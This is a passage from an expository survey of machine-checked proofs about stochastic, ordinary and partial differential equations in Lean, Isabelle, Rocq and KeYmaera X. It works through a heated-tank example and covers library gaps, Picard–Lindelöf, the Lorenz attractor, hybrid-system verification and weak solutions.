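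That last proof needs sample paths, which the theorem doesn't supply on long time intervals. Its solution is an element of a space in which two processes are equal if they differ only on a set of times and outcomes of total measure zero. A process with a momentary spike can then equal the zero process, so the fixed point doesn't determine whether the tank ever exceeds its limit. When $TL_b+\sqrt TL_\sigma<1$, MathFin also has a version of the solution with sample paths. On longer intervals, according to the README of *formal-mathfin*, nobody has yet connected the fixed point to a process with continuous adapted paths, and pathwise uniqueness is unproved. An earlier README, *Mathematical finance, formally verified*, had listed pathwise uniqueness as a landmark result.

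For particular equations one can write the solution down. The tank's is

$$X_t=m+(x_0-m)e^{-at}+s\int_0^t e^{-a(t-r)}\,dB_r ,$$

and by the isometry its variance is $s^2(1-e^{-2at})/(2a)$. With $a=0.1$ per hour and $s=1$ degree per square root of an hour, the standard deviation after 10 hours is about 2.1 degrees. Finance uses the same equation for interest rates, under the name of the Vasicek model, and MathFin uses the same explicit formula to price bonds. Yet the README lists the fact that this formula solves the equation as cited rather than proved. The product rule, applied to $e^{-at}$ and the remaining integral, should be enough to close that gap. For the standard model of share prices, $dS=rS\,dt+\sigma S\,dB$, Coelho did prove that the explicit path solves the equation at all times at once, but not that it is the fixed point from the general theorem.

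### Changing the drift

Girsanov's theorem removes the drift from a process by changing the probabilities of its paths. Suppose $B$ runs from time 0 to time 1, and give each path the weight $e^{-B_1-1/2}$. Paths that end at $-1$ now count 1.65 times as much as before, and those that end at 1 count 0.22 times as much. Under the new probabilities $B$ drifts downwards at speed 1, and $B_t+t$ is a Brownian motion. For a general drift $\theta$ the weight is

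$$\exp\Big(-\int_0^T\theta\,dB-\tfrac12\int_0^T\theta^2\,ds\Big).$$

In finance, this change of measure turns a market model with real-world trends into one in which prices are expected discounted payoffs. Engineers use it to estimate the probability of rare failures by simulating a model in which those failures are common and reweighting the results.

MathFin has the theorem for bounded predictable $\theta$, including the continuity of the new paths when those of $B$ are continuous. Before continuity was added, Coelho's documentation described the result as a Brownian motion, although the theorem gave only the joint laws at finitely many times. We can't yet use the theorem to compare our tank with plain noise, because the tank's drift $-a(X-m)$ is unbounded in the temperature. The usual condition for unbounded drifts is Novikov's, that $\exp(\tfrac12\int\theta^2 ds)$ has a finite mean, which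 MathFin lists as a gap.

### How MathFin counts its own gaps

In November 2026 the library had about 158,000 lines and a catalogue of 804 results from the literature. Coelho counts 766 as proved in full and 18 as restatements of theorems from mathlib or the BrownianMotion package. The other 20 are "reduced cores", which prove less than the results they are named after.

Eleven of the 20 assume their conclusions in a way that automatic checks for `sorry` or extra axioms would not detect. Each relies on a structure, a bundle of data and properties, that includes the textbook's conclusion as one of the properties. The "theorem" then assumes such a structure and extracts that property. These eleven include Novikov's condition, the general Girsanov theorem, the two-dimensional Itô formula, the reflection principle for Brownian motion, and the strong Markov property and ergodic theorem for Markov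 chains. Physical modellers want these results at least as much as financiers do. In finance proper, 657 of 666 entries have full proofs, compared with 109 of 138 in the rest of the catalogue.

A fully proved theorem can still be vacuous because nothing satisfies its assumptions. Coelho had reported a theorem that prices in a model with $n$ time steps converge to the continuous price. It assumed that the model allows no arbitrage (riskless profit) for every $n$, including $n=0$. When $n=0$, the step length is $T/0$, which Lean sets to 0, and the assumption fails, so the theorem applied to no market. Someone found this by reading the statement, and the repair was to require $n\ge1$.

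Coelho used an AI coding assistant throughout, and about a sixth of the lines come from two developments by Robert Martin. The BrownianMotion package still contains some unfinished proofs, but an automatic audit confirms that no theorem cited in the catalogue depends on them. Degenne's group released versions of the package for Lean 4.32 and a release candidate of 4.33 on 24 July 2026, according to Reservoir, the Lean package registry.

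### The general integral, and other proof assistants

Coelho could go quickly because the quadratic variation of Brownian motion is known in advance to be $t$. For a general local martingale $M$, one first has to construct it. The blueprint of Degenne's group, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, does this by applying the Doob–Meyer theorem to $\|M\|^2$ and taking the increasing part, $\langle M\rangle$. For each outcome, $\langle M\rangle$ defines a measure on time, which replaces ordinary length in the isometry. The later steps resemble Coelho's and end with a formula for any finite number of continuous semimartingales, which are sums of a local martingale and a process of finite variation.

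That would cover several sources of noise, and noise whose intensity is itself random. The values may lie in general normed spaces, so the state could be a whole temperature field. Most of this is still only planned. According to the slides *Stochastic integrals in Lean*, in January 2026 the group had the integral of simple processes, with its linearity and associativity, but still had to relate it to martingales and extend it to other integrands. Many proofs in the blueprint are blank or marked as to do. The two efforts are compatible, since the package lists properties that characterise a stochastic integral, and Coelho proved that MathFin's integral has them.

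Coelho found no counterpart in Isabelle or Rocq in June 2026. Keskin's Isabelle formalization of martingales does not include stochastic integration, and the Brownian motion added to Isabelle in November is only a starting point for an integral. In Rocq, *FormalML* has conditional expectation, martingale convergence and a proof of Dvoretzky's theorem on random approximation schemes, all for discrete-time processes. Even in Lean, other people have mostly assumed the integral. Coelho reports that 336 of the 450 graduate problems about stochastic processes in StochBench take the necessary properties as hypotheses because tools such as an Itô integral were missing.

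### What surrounds an equation

A physicist who has an SDE usually wants to know the distribution of $X_t$ and how it changes. The link is the generator

$$\mathcal L f=b f'+\tfrac12\sigma^2 f'' ,$$

which is the drift term in Itô's formula. The density $p$ of $X_t$ should then satisfy the Fokker–Planck equation,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial t}=-\frac{\partial}{\partial x}(b\,p)+\frac12\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x^2}(\sigma^2p).$$

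MathFin's published results do not include it. They do include the special case behind option pricing, where the density is an explicit Gaussian and the heat equation can be checked by hand. According to the README, that proof uses no SDE. For a process with continuous coefficients, taking means in Itô's formula with an $f$ that vanishes outside a bounded interval would give a weak form of the equation. This argument is short on paper, but the general SDE theorem doesn't yet produce such a process over long time intervals.

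There is little work on generators themselves. For the tank's equation, MathFin has a reduced core on how certain polynomials in $X$ decay on average, proved up to degree two. *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) uses Lean to check identities for a generator on a grid of spacing $h$, which hold exactly for every $h\neq0$. It also uses Lean to confirm that one formula needs its factor $h$ except when $h=1$. These algebraic results are useful, but they don't show that the grid model approaches the continuous one.

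The strong Markov property lets one restart a solution at a random time, such as when the tank first reaches 80 degrees. MathFin doesn't prove it for SDEs, and its version for Markov chains is one of the reduced cores that assume their own conclusion.

Jumps matter for a tank whose heater may suddenly fail. MathFin defines an integral against a compensated Poisson process, which counts random events and subtracts their expected number, and proves an isometry for this integral. Its theorems about processes that combine drift, Gaussian noise and jumps assume such a process as a structure, and the library constructs one only for the case without jumps. Processes with jumps are known to exist, but until someone constructs one in Lean, a result about a particular tank with jumps depends on that assumption.

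In practice most people simulate. The Euler–Maruyama scheme replaces the tank's equation by

$$X_{k+1}=X_k-a(X_k-m)h+s\,(B_{(k+1)h}-B_{kh}),$$

and textbooks prove that it converges to the true solution as $h$ shrinks. There seems to be no published machine-checked proof of this as of November 2026, although one could easily be sitting in a repository that few people have noticed. To prove it with MathFin, someone would first have to give the solution continuous paths on long intervals, since otherwise there is no path for the simulation to approach.

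## Ordinary differential equations and systems that switch between modes

Without its noise term, the tank's equation is an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which has the form $x'(t)=f(t,x(t))$. An initial value problem is an ODE together with a starting value $x(t_0)=x_0$. Some of these problems have a solution only for a limited time, and others have many solutions, even when the formula for $f$ is short.

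### Solutions that end and solutions that branch

The problem $x'=x^2$ with $x(0)=1$ has the solution $x(t)=1/(1-t)$, which exceeds every bound as $t$ approaches 1. The longest interval on which a solution exists is its maximal interval of existence, here all $t<1$. Lean makes this easy to miss because it sets $1/0$ to 0:

```
noncomputable def x (t : ℝ) : ℝ := 1 / (1 - t)

x 0 = 1 ∧ ∀ t, deriv x t = x t ^ 2     -- true, and provable
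```

At $t=1$ both sides of the equation are 0, because `deriv` is defined to be 0 where a function has no derivative, and division by zero is defined to give 0. After time 1 the formula satisfies the equation again, with negative values, so the equation written with `deriv` has a solution for all time. mathlib's own definition of a solution, `IsIntegralCurve`, excludes this function because it uses `HasDerivAt`, which requires the derivative to exist.

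A second definition, `IsIntegralCurveOn`, covers solutions on a set of times and uses the derivative relative to that set. This suits an interval because it gives one-sided derivatives at the ends. But the definition accepts any set, and at an isolated time every number is a relative derivative of every function. If the set contains only the hours at which somebody logged the tank's temperature, any sequence of readings satisfies any differential equation.

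The problem $x'=\sqrt{|x|}$ with $x(0)=0$ has infinitely many solutions. A solution can stay at 0 forever, or stay there until any time $c\ge 0$ and then follow $(t-c)^2/4$. The water level in a draining tank obeys nearly this equation with time reversed, and you can't tell from an empty tank when it ran dry.

If each starting value has exactly one solution, the flow $\varphi(x_0,t)$ is the state at time $t$ of the solution that starts at $x_0$ at time 0. The square-root equation has no flow because its solutions are not unique. Running a system for time $s$ and then for time $t$ is the same as running it for $s+t$, so $\varphi(x_0,s+t)=\varphi(\varphi(x_0,s),t)$ as long as the solutions last. For $x'=x^2$ the flow is $x_0/(1-x_0t)$, and for positive $x_0$ the solution lasts only until $t=1/x_0$.

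### The existence theorem in Isabelle and mathlib

The Picard–Lindelöf theorem gives conditions under which a solution exists and is unique. Yin and Kudryashov (2026), in *Integral Curves and Flows on Banach Manifolds in Lean*, describe mathlib's version. Take a closed ball of radius $a$ around $x_0$ and suppose that $f(t,x)$ is continuous in $t$, is Lipschitz in $x$ on the ball, and has length at most $L$ there. Then every starting point within distance $r$ of $x_0$ has a solution for as long as

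$$L\,|t-t_0|\le a-r .$$

A solution that moves at speed at most $L$ can't leave the ball in that time. The proof finds a fixed point of the Picard map, as in Coelho's theorem, but without the noise term. The number $r$ is a convenience that lets a user who wants a flow near $x_0$ supply one set of constants instead of a separate set for every starting point.

For $x'=x^2$ and $x_0=1$, the speed on the ball of radius $a$ around $x_0$ is at most $(1+a)^2$, so the theorem gives a solution up to time $a/(1+a)^2$. The best choice is $a=1$, which gives 1/4. By then $x$ is 4/3, and a second application adds 3/16. The solution blows up at time 1, and each application covers a quarter of the time left before then, so no finite number of them reaches time 1. The theorem does not apply to the square-root equation at 0, because the slope of the right-hand side is unbounded near 0 and no Lipschitz constant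 exists.

Immler and Hölzl's theorem in Isabelle requires less bookkeeping because the user doesn't have to name constants. As *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019) summarises it, $f$ is defined on an open interval of times and an open set of states, and the user shows that it is continuous in time and locally Lipschitz in the state. The states must belong to a space in which closed bounded sets are compact, which in practice means $\mathbb R^n$. mathlib allows any Banach space, but this is of limited help in physics because the heat equation for a whole temperature field isn't Lipschitz in the required sense. In Rocq, Makarov and Spitters proved the theorem for a single real-valued unknown.

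Isabelle has more theorems about how solutions behave. *Ordinary Differential Equations* (Immler, 2026) documents an AFP entry that defines the flow and its maximal interval of existence for any suitable equation, and proves that the flow depends continuously and differentiably on the starting point. The entry also includes a continuation theorem, by which a solution that stays in one compact set for as long as it exists must exist forever. Immler and Tan added the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. In the plane, a bounded solution that does not come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium approaches a periodic orbit, so the theorem rules out chaos in two dimensions.

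In Lean, Yin and Kudryashov proved existence and uniqueness of solutions to ODEs on manifolds, which are curved spaces such as the set of orientations of a satellite. They believe this is a first in any proof assistant. They also proved that solutions on a compact manifold exist for all time. The proof that solutions depend differentiably on the starting point was unfinished in May 2026, and the slides of Yin (2026), *ODE to Joy*, list what that proof still needed, including a theory of linear equations. The slides' wish list also includes concrete ODE problems, of which the library had few, and higher-order equations. For now, a user has to rewrite Newton's second law as a first-order system by hand.

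mathlib gets uniqueness from Grönwall's inequality, which is also useful by itself. Let two functions start at most $\delta$ apart and satisfy the equation up to errors in the rate that total at most $\varepsilon$. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K>0$, then after time $t$ they are at most

$$\delta e^{Kt}+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}\big(e^{Kt}-1\big)$$

apart. With $\delta=\varepsilon=0$ they are equal. For the tank, $K$ is 0.1 per hour. If the starting temperature is off by half a degree and the model's rate by 0.2 degrees per hour, the bound after 48 hours is 302 degrees. The actual discrepancy is less than 2 degrees. The Lipschitz constant only measures how strongly the rate responds to a change in temperature, and the bound has to allow for a response in the wrong direction. A tank's response pulls its temperature back.

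### Stability

Lyapunov's method uses the direction of change to prove that an equilibrium is stable. An equilibrium is a state that the system stays in once there, like the tank's steady temperature $m$. It is stable if solutions stay as close to it as one likes, provided they start close enough. The proof needs a function $V$ that is 0 at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere nearby, and never increasing along a solution. If $a$ is the tank's rate of return to $m$, then $V=(T-m)^2$ works, because its derivative along a solution is $-2aV$, which is never positive.

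*Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) proves Lyapunov's theorem on top of MathComp-Analysis. On a small sphere around the equilibrium, the Lyapunov function $V$ has a positive minimum $c$. Solutions that start inside the sphere with $V<c$ can't cross it, because $V$ would have to rise to at least $c$, and it never increases along solutions. The library already had nearly everything the proof needed, except the extreme value theorem for vectors. Cohen and Rouhling had earlier proved LaSalle's invariance principle in Rocq, which helps to show that solutions approach the equilibrium rather than just stay near it. There is also a Rocq proof about a controller that swings up a pendulum.

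Doll and Shames (2026) have begun a Lean library for control theory, described in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*, with Lyapunov theorems for points and for sets. They develop the mathematics that mathlib lacks in a form they hope to contribute back. *Global Convergence of Detailed Balanced Mass Action Systems* (2026) proves convergence in Lean for a class of chemical reaction models. One of its theorems bounds the logarithm of every concentration. On paper, this bound keeps the concentrations away from 0, but mathlib defines $\log 0$ as 0, so a concentration of 0 also satisfies it. The Lean version therefore has to state positivity separately.

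Someone still has to find $V$. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation whose right-hand side is a homogeneous polynomial with rational coefficients, whether the equilibrium is stable and all solutions converge to it. The main results have Lean proofs, which encode the halting problem in differential equations.

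### Computing where a solution is

An existence theorem gives little information about where the solution goes. For $x'=x^2$, Picard–Lindelöf with $a=1$ puts $x(0.1)$ somewhere between 0 and 2. An enclosure is much more informative. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) describes a program that computes enclosures and an Isabelle proof that they are correct.

The user supplies $f$ as a formula, so the program can differentiate it symbolically. The program also has to represent sets of states. Plain intervals don't record how quantities are related, so for $x$ in $[0,2]$, interval arithmetic puts $x-x$ in $[-2,2]$. Immler's solver writes $x$ as $1+\varepsilon_1$, where $\varepsilon_1$ is an unknown number in $[-1,1]$, so $x-x$ is exactly 0. Several coordinates can share unknowns, and the resulting sets are zonotopes, polytopes symmetric about their centre. Multiplication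 adds a new unknown for the error of treating the product as linear.

Each time step has two parts. First the solver looks for a rough box $X$ that contains the solution during the whole step. If $X_0$ is the current set and $h$ the step length, it is enough that

$$X_0+[0,h]\cdot f(X)\subseteq X .$$

This also proves that the solution exists until time $h$. For $x'=x^2$, $X_0=\{1\}$ and $h=0.1$, the box $X=[1,1.2]$ works because it contains the left side, $[1,1.144]$. With $h=0.3$ no box works, because its upper endpoint $b$ would have to satisfy $1+0.3\,b^2\le b$, which has no real solution. The longest possible step is $1/4$, the same limit as in the existence theorem.

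In the second part, the solver applies a Runge–Kutta formula, a standard way to approximate a solution, and bounds its error with the rough box. In the example, one version of the formula gives 1.1105. Its error has the form $0.0005\,(2x^4-1)$ for some $x$ in $[1,1.144]$, so the true value lies between 1.1110 and 1.1118. It is $1/0.9=1.1111\ldots$

The solver adjusts the step length and splits sets that grow too large. Immler didn't have to prove that it makes these choices well, because a bad choice only makes the solver slower or its results less precise. The correctness theorem applies only when the solver returns a result, which it may not do. For $x'=x^2$ with $x(0)=1$, the solver can't get past time 1, however small the steps.

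### The Lorenz attractor

Edward Lorenz published three equations in 1963 as a simplified model of the atmosphere. Simulated solutions circle two lobes in an unpredictable order, and tiny differences at the start lead to very different paths. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) gives a computer-assisted proof that this behaviour is not an artefact of simulation. Tucker's program wasn't verified, and he found and fixed bugs in it himself.

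Tucker follows solutions from one crossing of the plane $z=27$ to the next. The program covers a region $N$ of this plane with small rectangles, encloses all solutions that start in each, and checks that they return to $N$, so no solution that starts in $N$ escapes. It also tracks how small displacements grow along the way by solving an equation for the derivative of the flow, which raises the number of unknowns from 3 to 12. For each rectangle, the flow must carry a narrow cone of directions into the cones where the solutions return, and displacements in the cone must grow by a stated factor, which makes solutions sensitive to small differences.

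Immler condensed Tucker's output into 400 records, each with a rectangle, a cone and growth factors, and ran the verified solver on all of them. This took 6 hours and 33 minutes on 22 cores, or 132 hours of processor time. Tucker's own C++ program needed about 30 hours on a different machine, so the verified solver used less than five times as much processor time. Only about 3,000 of the roughly 45,000 lines in the Isabelle development are specific to Lorenz, and the rest works for other equations.

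The result depends on bounds that Immler assumed without proving them in Isabelle. They describe the motion inside a small cube around the origin, where the solver stops because some solutions slow down towards the origin and would take infinitely many steps to reach it. Tucker had derived these bounds by hand in more than 24 pages of analysis. Isabelle's kernel also didn't check the computation step by step. Isabelle translated the program into Standard ML, ran it and accepted the answer, so one has to trust the translation and the compiler. Finally, the step from the numerical bounds to a chaotic attractor was still on paper. It needs theorems about manifolds that Isabelle didn't have in 2018.

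mathlib's ODE theory has no solver of this kind, since Yin and Kudryashov left computation out. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) brings another technique to Lean. One starts from a numerical approximation and checks an inequality which implies that a true solution lies within a certain radius of it.

### An epidemic model, from equation to theorems

Many safety claims about a concrete model don't need numbers at every instant. Hulak, Ramos and de Queiroz (2026), in *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas*, analysed the standard equations for an epidemic in Isabelle,

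$$S'=-\beta SI,\qquad I'=\beta SI-\gamma I,\qquad R'=\gamma I ,$$

where $S$, $I$ and $R$ count the susceptible, infectious and recovered.

They took the existence theorem, the flow, the maximal interval and the continuation theorem from the AFP. Their own work began with showing that solutions last forever, and here the order of the proof matters. On paper one says that the three numbers are non-negative and add up to a constant $N$, so the solution stays in a bounded region and can't blow up. But one may not assume that the solution stays there at all future times before knowing that it exists at those times. So they proved both facts only for times at which the solution already exists, and then applied the continuation theorem. For non-negativity they wrote the second equation as $I'=(\beta S-\gamma)\,I$, which gives

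$$I(t)=I(0)\,\exp\Big(\int_0^t(\beta S(s)-\gamma)\,ds\Big),$$

so $I$ keeps its sign whatever $S$ does. $S$ works the same way.

They also proved that $S$ never rises and $R$ never falls, that $I$ grows exactly when someone is infectious and $\beta S>\gamma$, and that $I+S-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\ln S$ is constant if $S$ starts above 0. The last fact is the most useful for bounding the number of infectious people. For example, if one person in a population of 1,000 is initially infectious, the rest are susceptible, and $\gamma/\beta=200$, then $I=1000-S+200\ln(S/999)$ at all times. The right-hand side is largest at $S=200$, so there are never more than 478 infectious people at once. A hospital planner could use this bound without knowing whether or when the epidemic peaks. Hulak and colleagues didn't prove that a peak exists or how many people are never infected.

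The development has about 2,050 lines, and about half connect the equations to the AFP's flow, a step that textbooks usually cover in a sentence. It is a standalone repository that was private when the paper appeared, and it is tied to the 2024 releases of Isabelle and the AFP. The generic lemmas cover only equations of the form $X'=f(t)X$ and sums of three compartments, so a model with an incubation period would need new lemmas.

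### Systems that switch

Suppose the tank's heater is on when the temperature is below 60 degrees and off otherwise. Once the temperature has risen to 60, the differential equation has no solution from then on. The temperature can't keep rising, because the heater is off, and it can't fall, because the heater would come on. It can't stay at 60 either, because the tank cools when the heater is off. Real thermostats avoid the problem by acting only at certain moments. A model that combines continuous motion with discrete actions in this way is called a hybrid system.

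Differential dynamic logic, which André Platzer developed, is a logic for such models. A hybrid program combines assignments, tests, choices and loops with differential equations, and the formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of the program $\alpha$. KeYmaera X is a prover for this logic. Consider a tank that cools at a rate of 0.1 per hour towards a room at 20 degrees, and with the heater on approaches 100 degrees instead. The controller sets the clock $t$ to 0, reads the temperature $T$, and sets the target $m$ to 20 if $T\ge 75$ and to 100 if not. The claim that the tank never exceeds 80 degrees is

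$$T\le 80\;\rightarrow\;\big[\big(\mathit{ctrl};\ \{T'=-0.1\,(T-m),\ t'=1\ \&\ t\le 2\}\big)^{*}\big]\;T\le 80 .$$

The star repeats the program any number of times. The condition after the ampersand limits the continuous motion to 2 hours before the controller acts again. The motion can stop at any earlier moment, so the formula covers the temperature at all times, not only when the controller measures it.

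The proof shows that each round preserves $T\le 80$. With the heater off, a tank at 75 degrees or more only cools. With the heater on, one can solve the equation, but the solution contains an exponential, and automatic methods handle polynomials much better. So one looks for a polynomial bound such as $g\le 0$ with $g=T-75-2.5t$. Along the motion,

$$g'=-0.1\,g-0.25\,t\le -0.1\,g ,$$

so if $g$ starts at or below 0, it stays there. At $t\le 2$ this gives $T\le 80$. This is a proof by differential invariant, which never needs the solution.

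Jonathan Julián Huerta y Munive's AFP entry on verification components for hybrid systems contains a thermostat like this one, but with a lower limit as well. The entry bounds the time between readings by a logarithm, which here would be $10\ln(25/20)$, or about 2.2 hours. The theorem assumes that the controller meets its deadline, because a run with a late reading isn't a run of the program. It also assumes exact readings, instant switching and the right constants. If the thermometer can read one degree low, the tank may really be at 76 degrees when the controller leaves the heater on, and it can reach 80.4 within the 2 hours. The theorem also doesn't cover the rounding in the real controller's arithmetic or the draughts in the stochastic model.

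Existence also needs separate attention here. If $x=1$ and $t=0$ at the start, the formula $[x'=x^2,\ t'=1]\;t<1$ holds, because the solution, and so every run, ends before time 1. Any claim about what happens after time 1 is then also true, because no run lasts long enough to violate it. Tan and Platzer treat existence and liveness (the claim that a system eventually reaches some state) within the same logic, and a model whose equations could blow up needs such a proof as well as a safety proof.

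KeYmaera X is a separate program with its own small kernel, and it hands questions about real arithmetic to outside solvers. A theorem proved there can't be cited directly in Isabelle or Lean alongside a theorem about sensors or Brownian motion. Another AFP entry, by Rose Bohrer, formalizes differential dynamic logic in Isabelle and proves its rules sound, which justifies the logic but doesn't import particular proofs. The components in *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* define hybrid programs directly on Immler and Hölzl's flows, so verifying a controller produces an ordinary Isabelle theorem about the same solutions as the rest of the ODE library. Hulak and colleagues concede that a proof of the epidemic's safety bounds alone might be shorter in a hybrid-systems prover, but they chose Isabelle so that later developments could import the results.

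The tools also differ in what they verify. Immler proved the solver correct once, and every later run relies on that proof. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) leaves the solver unverified and turns each of its results into a proof in differential dynamic logic. The hard part is proving that one zonotope contains another. General methods for real arithmetic are too slow for this, so a numerical solver supplies a witness that is easy to check. *Linear Axiomatization of Linear Differential Equations* (2026) does the same for linear equations, using zonotopes from the tool JuliaReach that are slightly enlarged to account for its rounding errors. Certificates let engineers keep their fast, unverified software, but every computation needs a new proof.

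## Partial differential equations

In a large tank the temperature $u$ varies with the place $x$ as well as the time $t$. If heat spreads only by conduction, it obeys

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)+f .$$

Here $a(x)$ is how well the material at $x$ conducts heat, $f$ is the heat supplied there, and units are chosen so that the heat capacity is 1. An equation that relates derivatives in several variables, as this one does, is a partial differential equation (PDE). Once the temperature stops changing, the left side is 0, which leaves the steady equation $-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)=f$. The two general PDE libraries of 2026 deal with this steady case.

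### Weak derivatives and weak solutions

In a wall made of two materials, the true temperature $u$ does not satisfy even the steady equation at the join. Suppose the wall runs from $x=0$ to $x=1$, with conductivity $a=1$ in the left half and $a=3$ in the right half, and its faces are held at temperatures 0 and 1. With no heat source, the same amount of heat crosses every point, so $a\,u'$ is constant. The slope $u'$ is therefore $3/2$ on the left and $1/2$ on the right, so $u$ has no derivative at the join.

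Mathlib's `deriv` returns 0 where a function is not differentiable, so the equation written with `deriv` holds at every point for the true temperature. This hides the problem but creates a worse one, because the equation also holds for $u(x)=x$, for which three times as much heat reaches the join as leaves it.

The usual cure is to multiply the equation by a test function $\varphi$, which is smooth and vanishes near the ends, and integrate by parts. This moves one derivative from the heat flow to $\varphi$:

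$$\int_0^1 a\,u'\,\varphi'\,dx=0\quad\text{for every test function }\varphi .$$

If $u$ has slope $p$ on the left and $q$ on the right, the integral is $(p-3q)\,\varphi(1/2)$. It is zero for every $\varphi$ only if $p=3q$, and the temperatures at the faces give $p+q=2$. So $p=3/2$ and $q=1/2$, which rules out the false solution.

The same method defines derivatives for functions that have no classical derivative. A function $g$ is the weak derivative of $f$ in direction $i$ if $\int f\,\partial_i\varphi=-\int g\,\varphi$ for every test function $\varphi$. The weak derivative of $|x|$ is $-1$ for $x<0$ and $1$ for $x>0$, and its value at 0 doesn't matter. The energy that jumps from 0 to 1 at time 0, whose `deriv` is 0 at all times, has no weak derivative, because no function $g$ satisfies $\int g\,\varphi=\varphi(0)$ for every $\varphi$. A conservation law stated with weak derivatives is therefore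 correctly false for this energy.

The rule that sends $\varphi$ to $\varphi(0)$ is still useful. Physicists call it the Dirac delta and use it to model a point source. It is a distribution, which is a continuous linear rule that assigns a number to each test function. Every distribution has derivatives of all orders, and they are distributions too.

The Sobolev space $W^{k,p}(\Omega)$ contains the functions in $L^p(\Omega)$ whose weak derivatives up to order $k$ are also in $L^p(\Omega)$. For heat conduction the important one is $H^1=W^{1,2}$, in which the function and its gradient have finite mean squares. Its subspace $H^1_0$ contains the limits of test functions, and membership in it is how one expresses that $u$ is 0 on the boundary. A weak solution of the steady equation with boundary temperature 0 is a $u$ in $H^1_0(\Omega)$ with

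$$\int_\Omega a\nabla u\cdot\nabla v=\int_\Omega f\,v\quad\text{for every } v \text{ in } H^1_0(\Omega).$$

Weak solutions are much easier to find than classical ones, because $H^1_0$ is a Hilbert space and so contains the limits of its Cauchy sequences. Proving that a weak solution is also continuous or differentiable is a separate task, called regularity theory.

### What existed before 2026

The main tool for proving that solutions exist is the Lax–Milgram theorem. Let $B[u,v]$ be a continuous bilinear form on a Hilbert space $H$ that is coercive, meaning that $B[u,u]\ge\beta\|u\|^2$ for some $\beta>0$. Then for every continuous linear functional $F$ there is exactly one $u$ with $B[u,v]=F(v)$ for all $v$. To prove this, one writes $B[u,v]$ as $\langle Au,v\rangle$ for a linear operator $A$. Coercivity gives $\|Au\|\ge\beta\|u\|$, so $A$ is injective and its range is closed. If $w$ is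 orthogonal to the range, then $0=\langle Aw,w\rangle\ge\beta\|w\|^2$, so $w=0$ and $A$ is surjective.

Boldo and four colleagues proved this theorem in Coq in 2017. *Formalization of De Giorgi-Nash-Moser Theory in Lean* (Armstrong and Kempe, 2026) cites their work as a precursor. The theorem is also in mathlib. But it is abstract, and applying it to heat requires constructing the space $H^1_0$ and proving that the form is coercive on it.

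Another precursor is the Gagliardo–Nirenberg–Sobolev inequality, which van Doorn and Macbeth formalized for mathlib in 2024. In $n$ dimensions, with $p<n$, it bounds a function by its gradient:

$$\|u\|_{L^{p^*}}\le C\,\|\nabla u\|_{L^p},\qquad \frac1{p^*}=\frac1p-\frac1n .$$

In three dimensions, a function $u$ with a square-integrable gradient is thus in $L^6$, an exponent four higher than the gradient's. The mathlib version covers continuously differentiable functions that vanish outside a bounded set, so it still had to be extended to functions with only weak derivatives.

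Doll (2025), in *Formalizing Schwartz functions and tempered distributions*, approached the subject through the Fourier transform. A Schwartz function is smooth and, with all its derivatives, decays faster than any inverse power of the distance from the origin. A tempered distribution is a continuous linear functional on these functions. Doll's Lean definition avoids coordinates and lets the functions take vector values. Vector values are needed to state that the derivative of a Schwartz function is a Schwartz function, because derivatives in mathlib take linear maps as values.

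The Fourier transform of a tempered distribution $T$ is defined by $(\mathcal FT)(\varphi)=T(\mathcal F\varphi)$. It turns derivatives into multiplication, so on the whole of space the equation $-\Delta u+u=f$ becomes

$$(1+4\pi^2|\xi|^2)\,\hat u(\xi)=\hat f(\xi),$$

which one solves by dividing. Doll defined Sobolev spaces in the same spirit, by requiring $(1+|\xi|^2)^{s/2}\,\hat u$ to be square-integrable. This was the first theory of tempered distributions in any proof assistant. It works on the whole of space, however, and a tank has walls. In October 2025 Doll concluded that it was "currently not possible" to formalize non-trivial results about solutions of PDEs.

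Six months later Armstrong and Kempe quoted this remark and reported that large language models had changed the situation.

### Continuity in rough materials

Armstrong and Kempe study $-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u)=0$ in a ball of radius 1. The conductivity $a$ may be any measurable function, even one that is discontinuous everywhere, as long as it stays between two positive bounds, which they scale to 1 and $\Lambda$. In 1957 and 1958 De Giorgi and Nash independently proved that every weak solution is continuous, which settled Hilbert's nineteenth problem. Moser later gave another proof and a stronger result, the Harnack inequality.

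The Lean version of Harnack's inequality concerns a positive weak solution $u$:

$$\sup_{B_{1/2}}u\;\le\;e^{C\sqrt\Lambda}\,\inf_{B_{1/2}}u ,$$

where $B_{1/2}$ is the concentric ball of half the radius and $C$ depends only on the dimension. If a composite has no heat source inside, its hottest inner point is at most a fixed factor hotter than its coldest, whatever the arrangement of its materials. (Temperatures here are relative to some lower reference.) The square root is the best possible dependence on $\Lambda$. A material with $\Lambda=100$ has $10C$ in the exponent, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the materials become more different.

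Their proof starts by showing that solutions are bounded. For a level $k$, one takes the part of $u$ above $k$, multiplies it by a cutoff and uses the product as the test function. De Giorgi's idea was to raise the level and shrink the ball at the same time. If $Y_n$ is the integral of the squared excess at stage $n$, the inequality above leads to

$$Y_{n+1}\le C\,B^n\,Y_n^{1+\alpha}.$$

The factor $B^n$ grows, but raising a small $Y_n$ to the power $1+\alpha$ makes it smaller. With $C=1$, $B=2$, $\alpha=1$ and equality at every step, starting at $Y_0=1/2$ gives $1/4, 1/8, 1/16$ and so on, while starting at $0.6$ gives a sequence that eventually grows without bound. So if the initial excess is below a threshold, nothing remains above the final level, and $u$ is bounded there.

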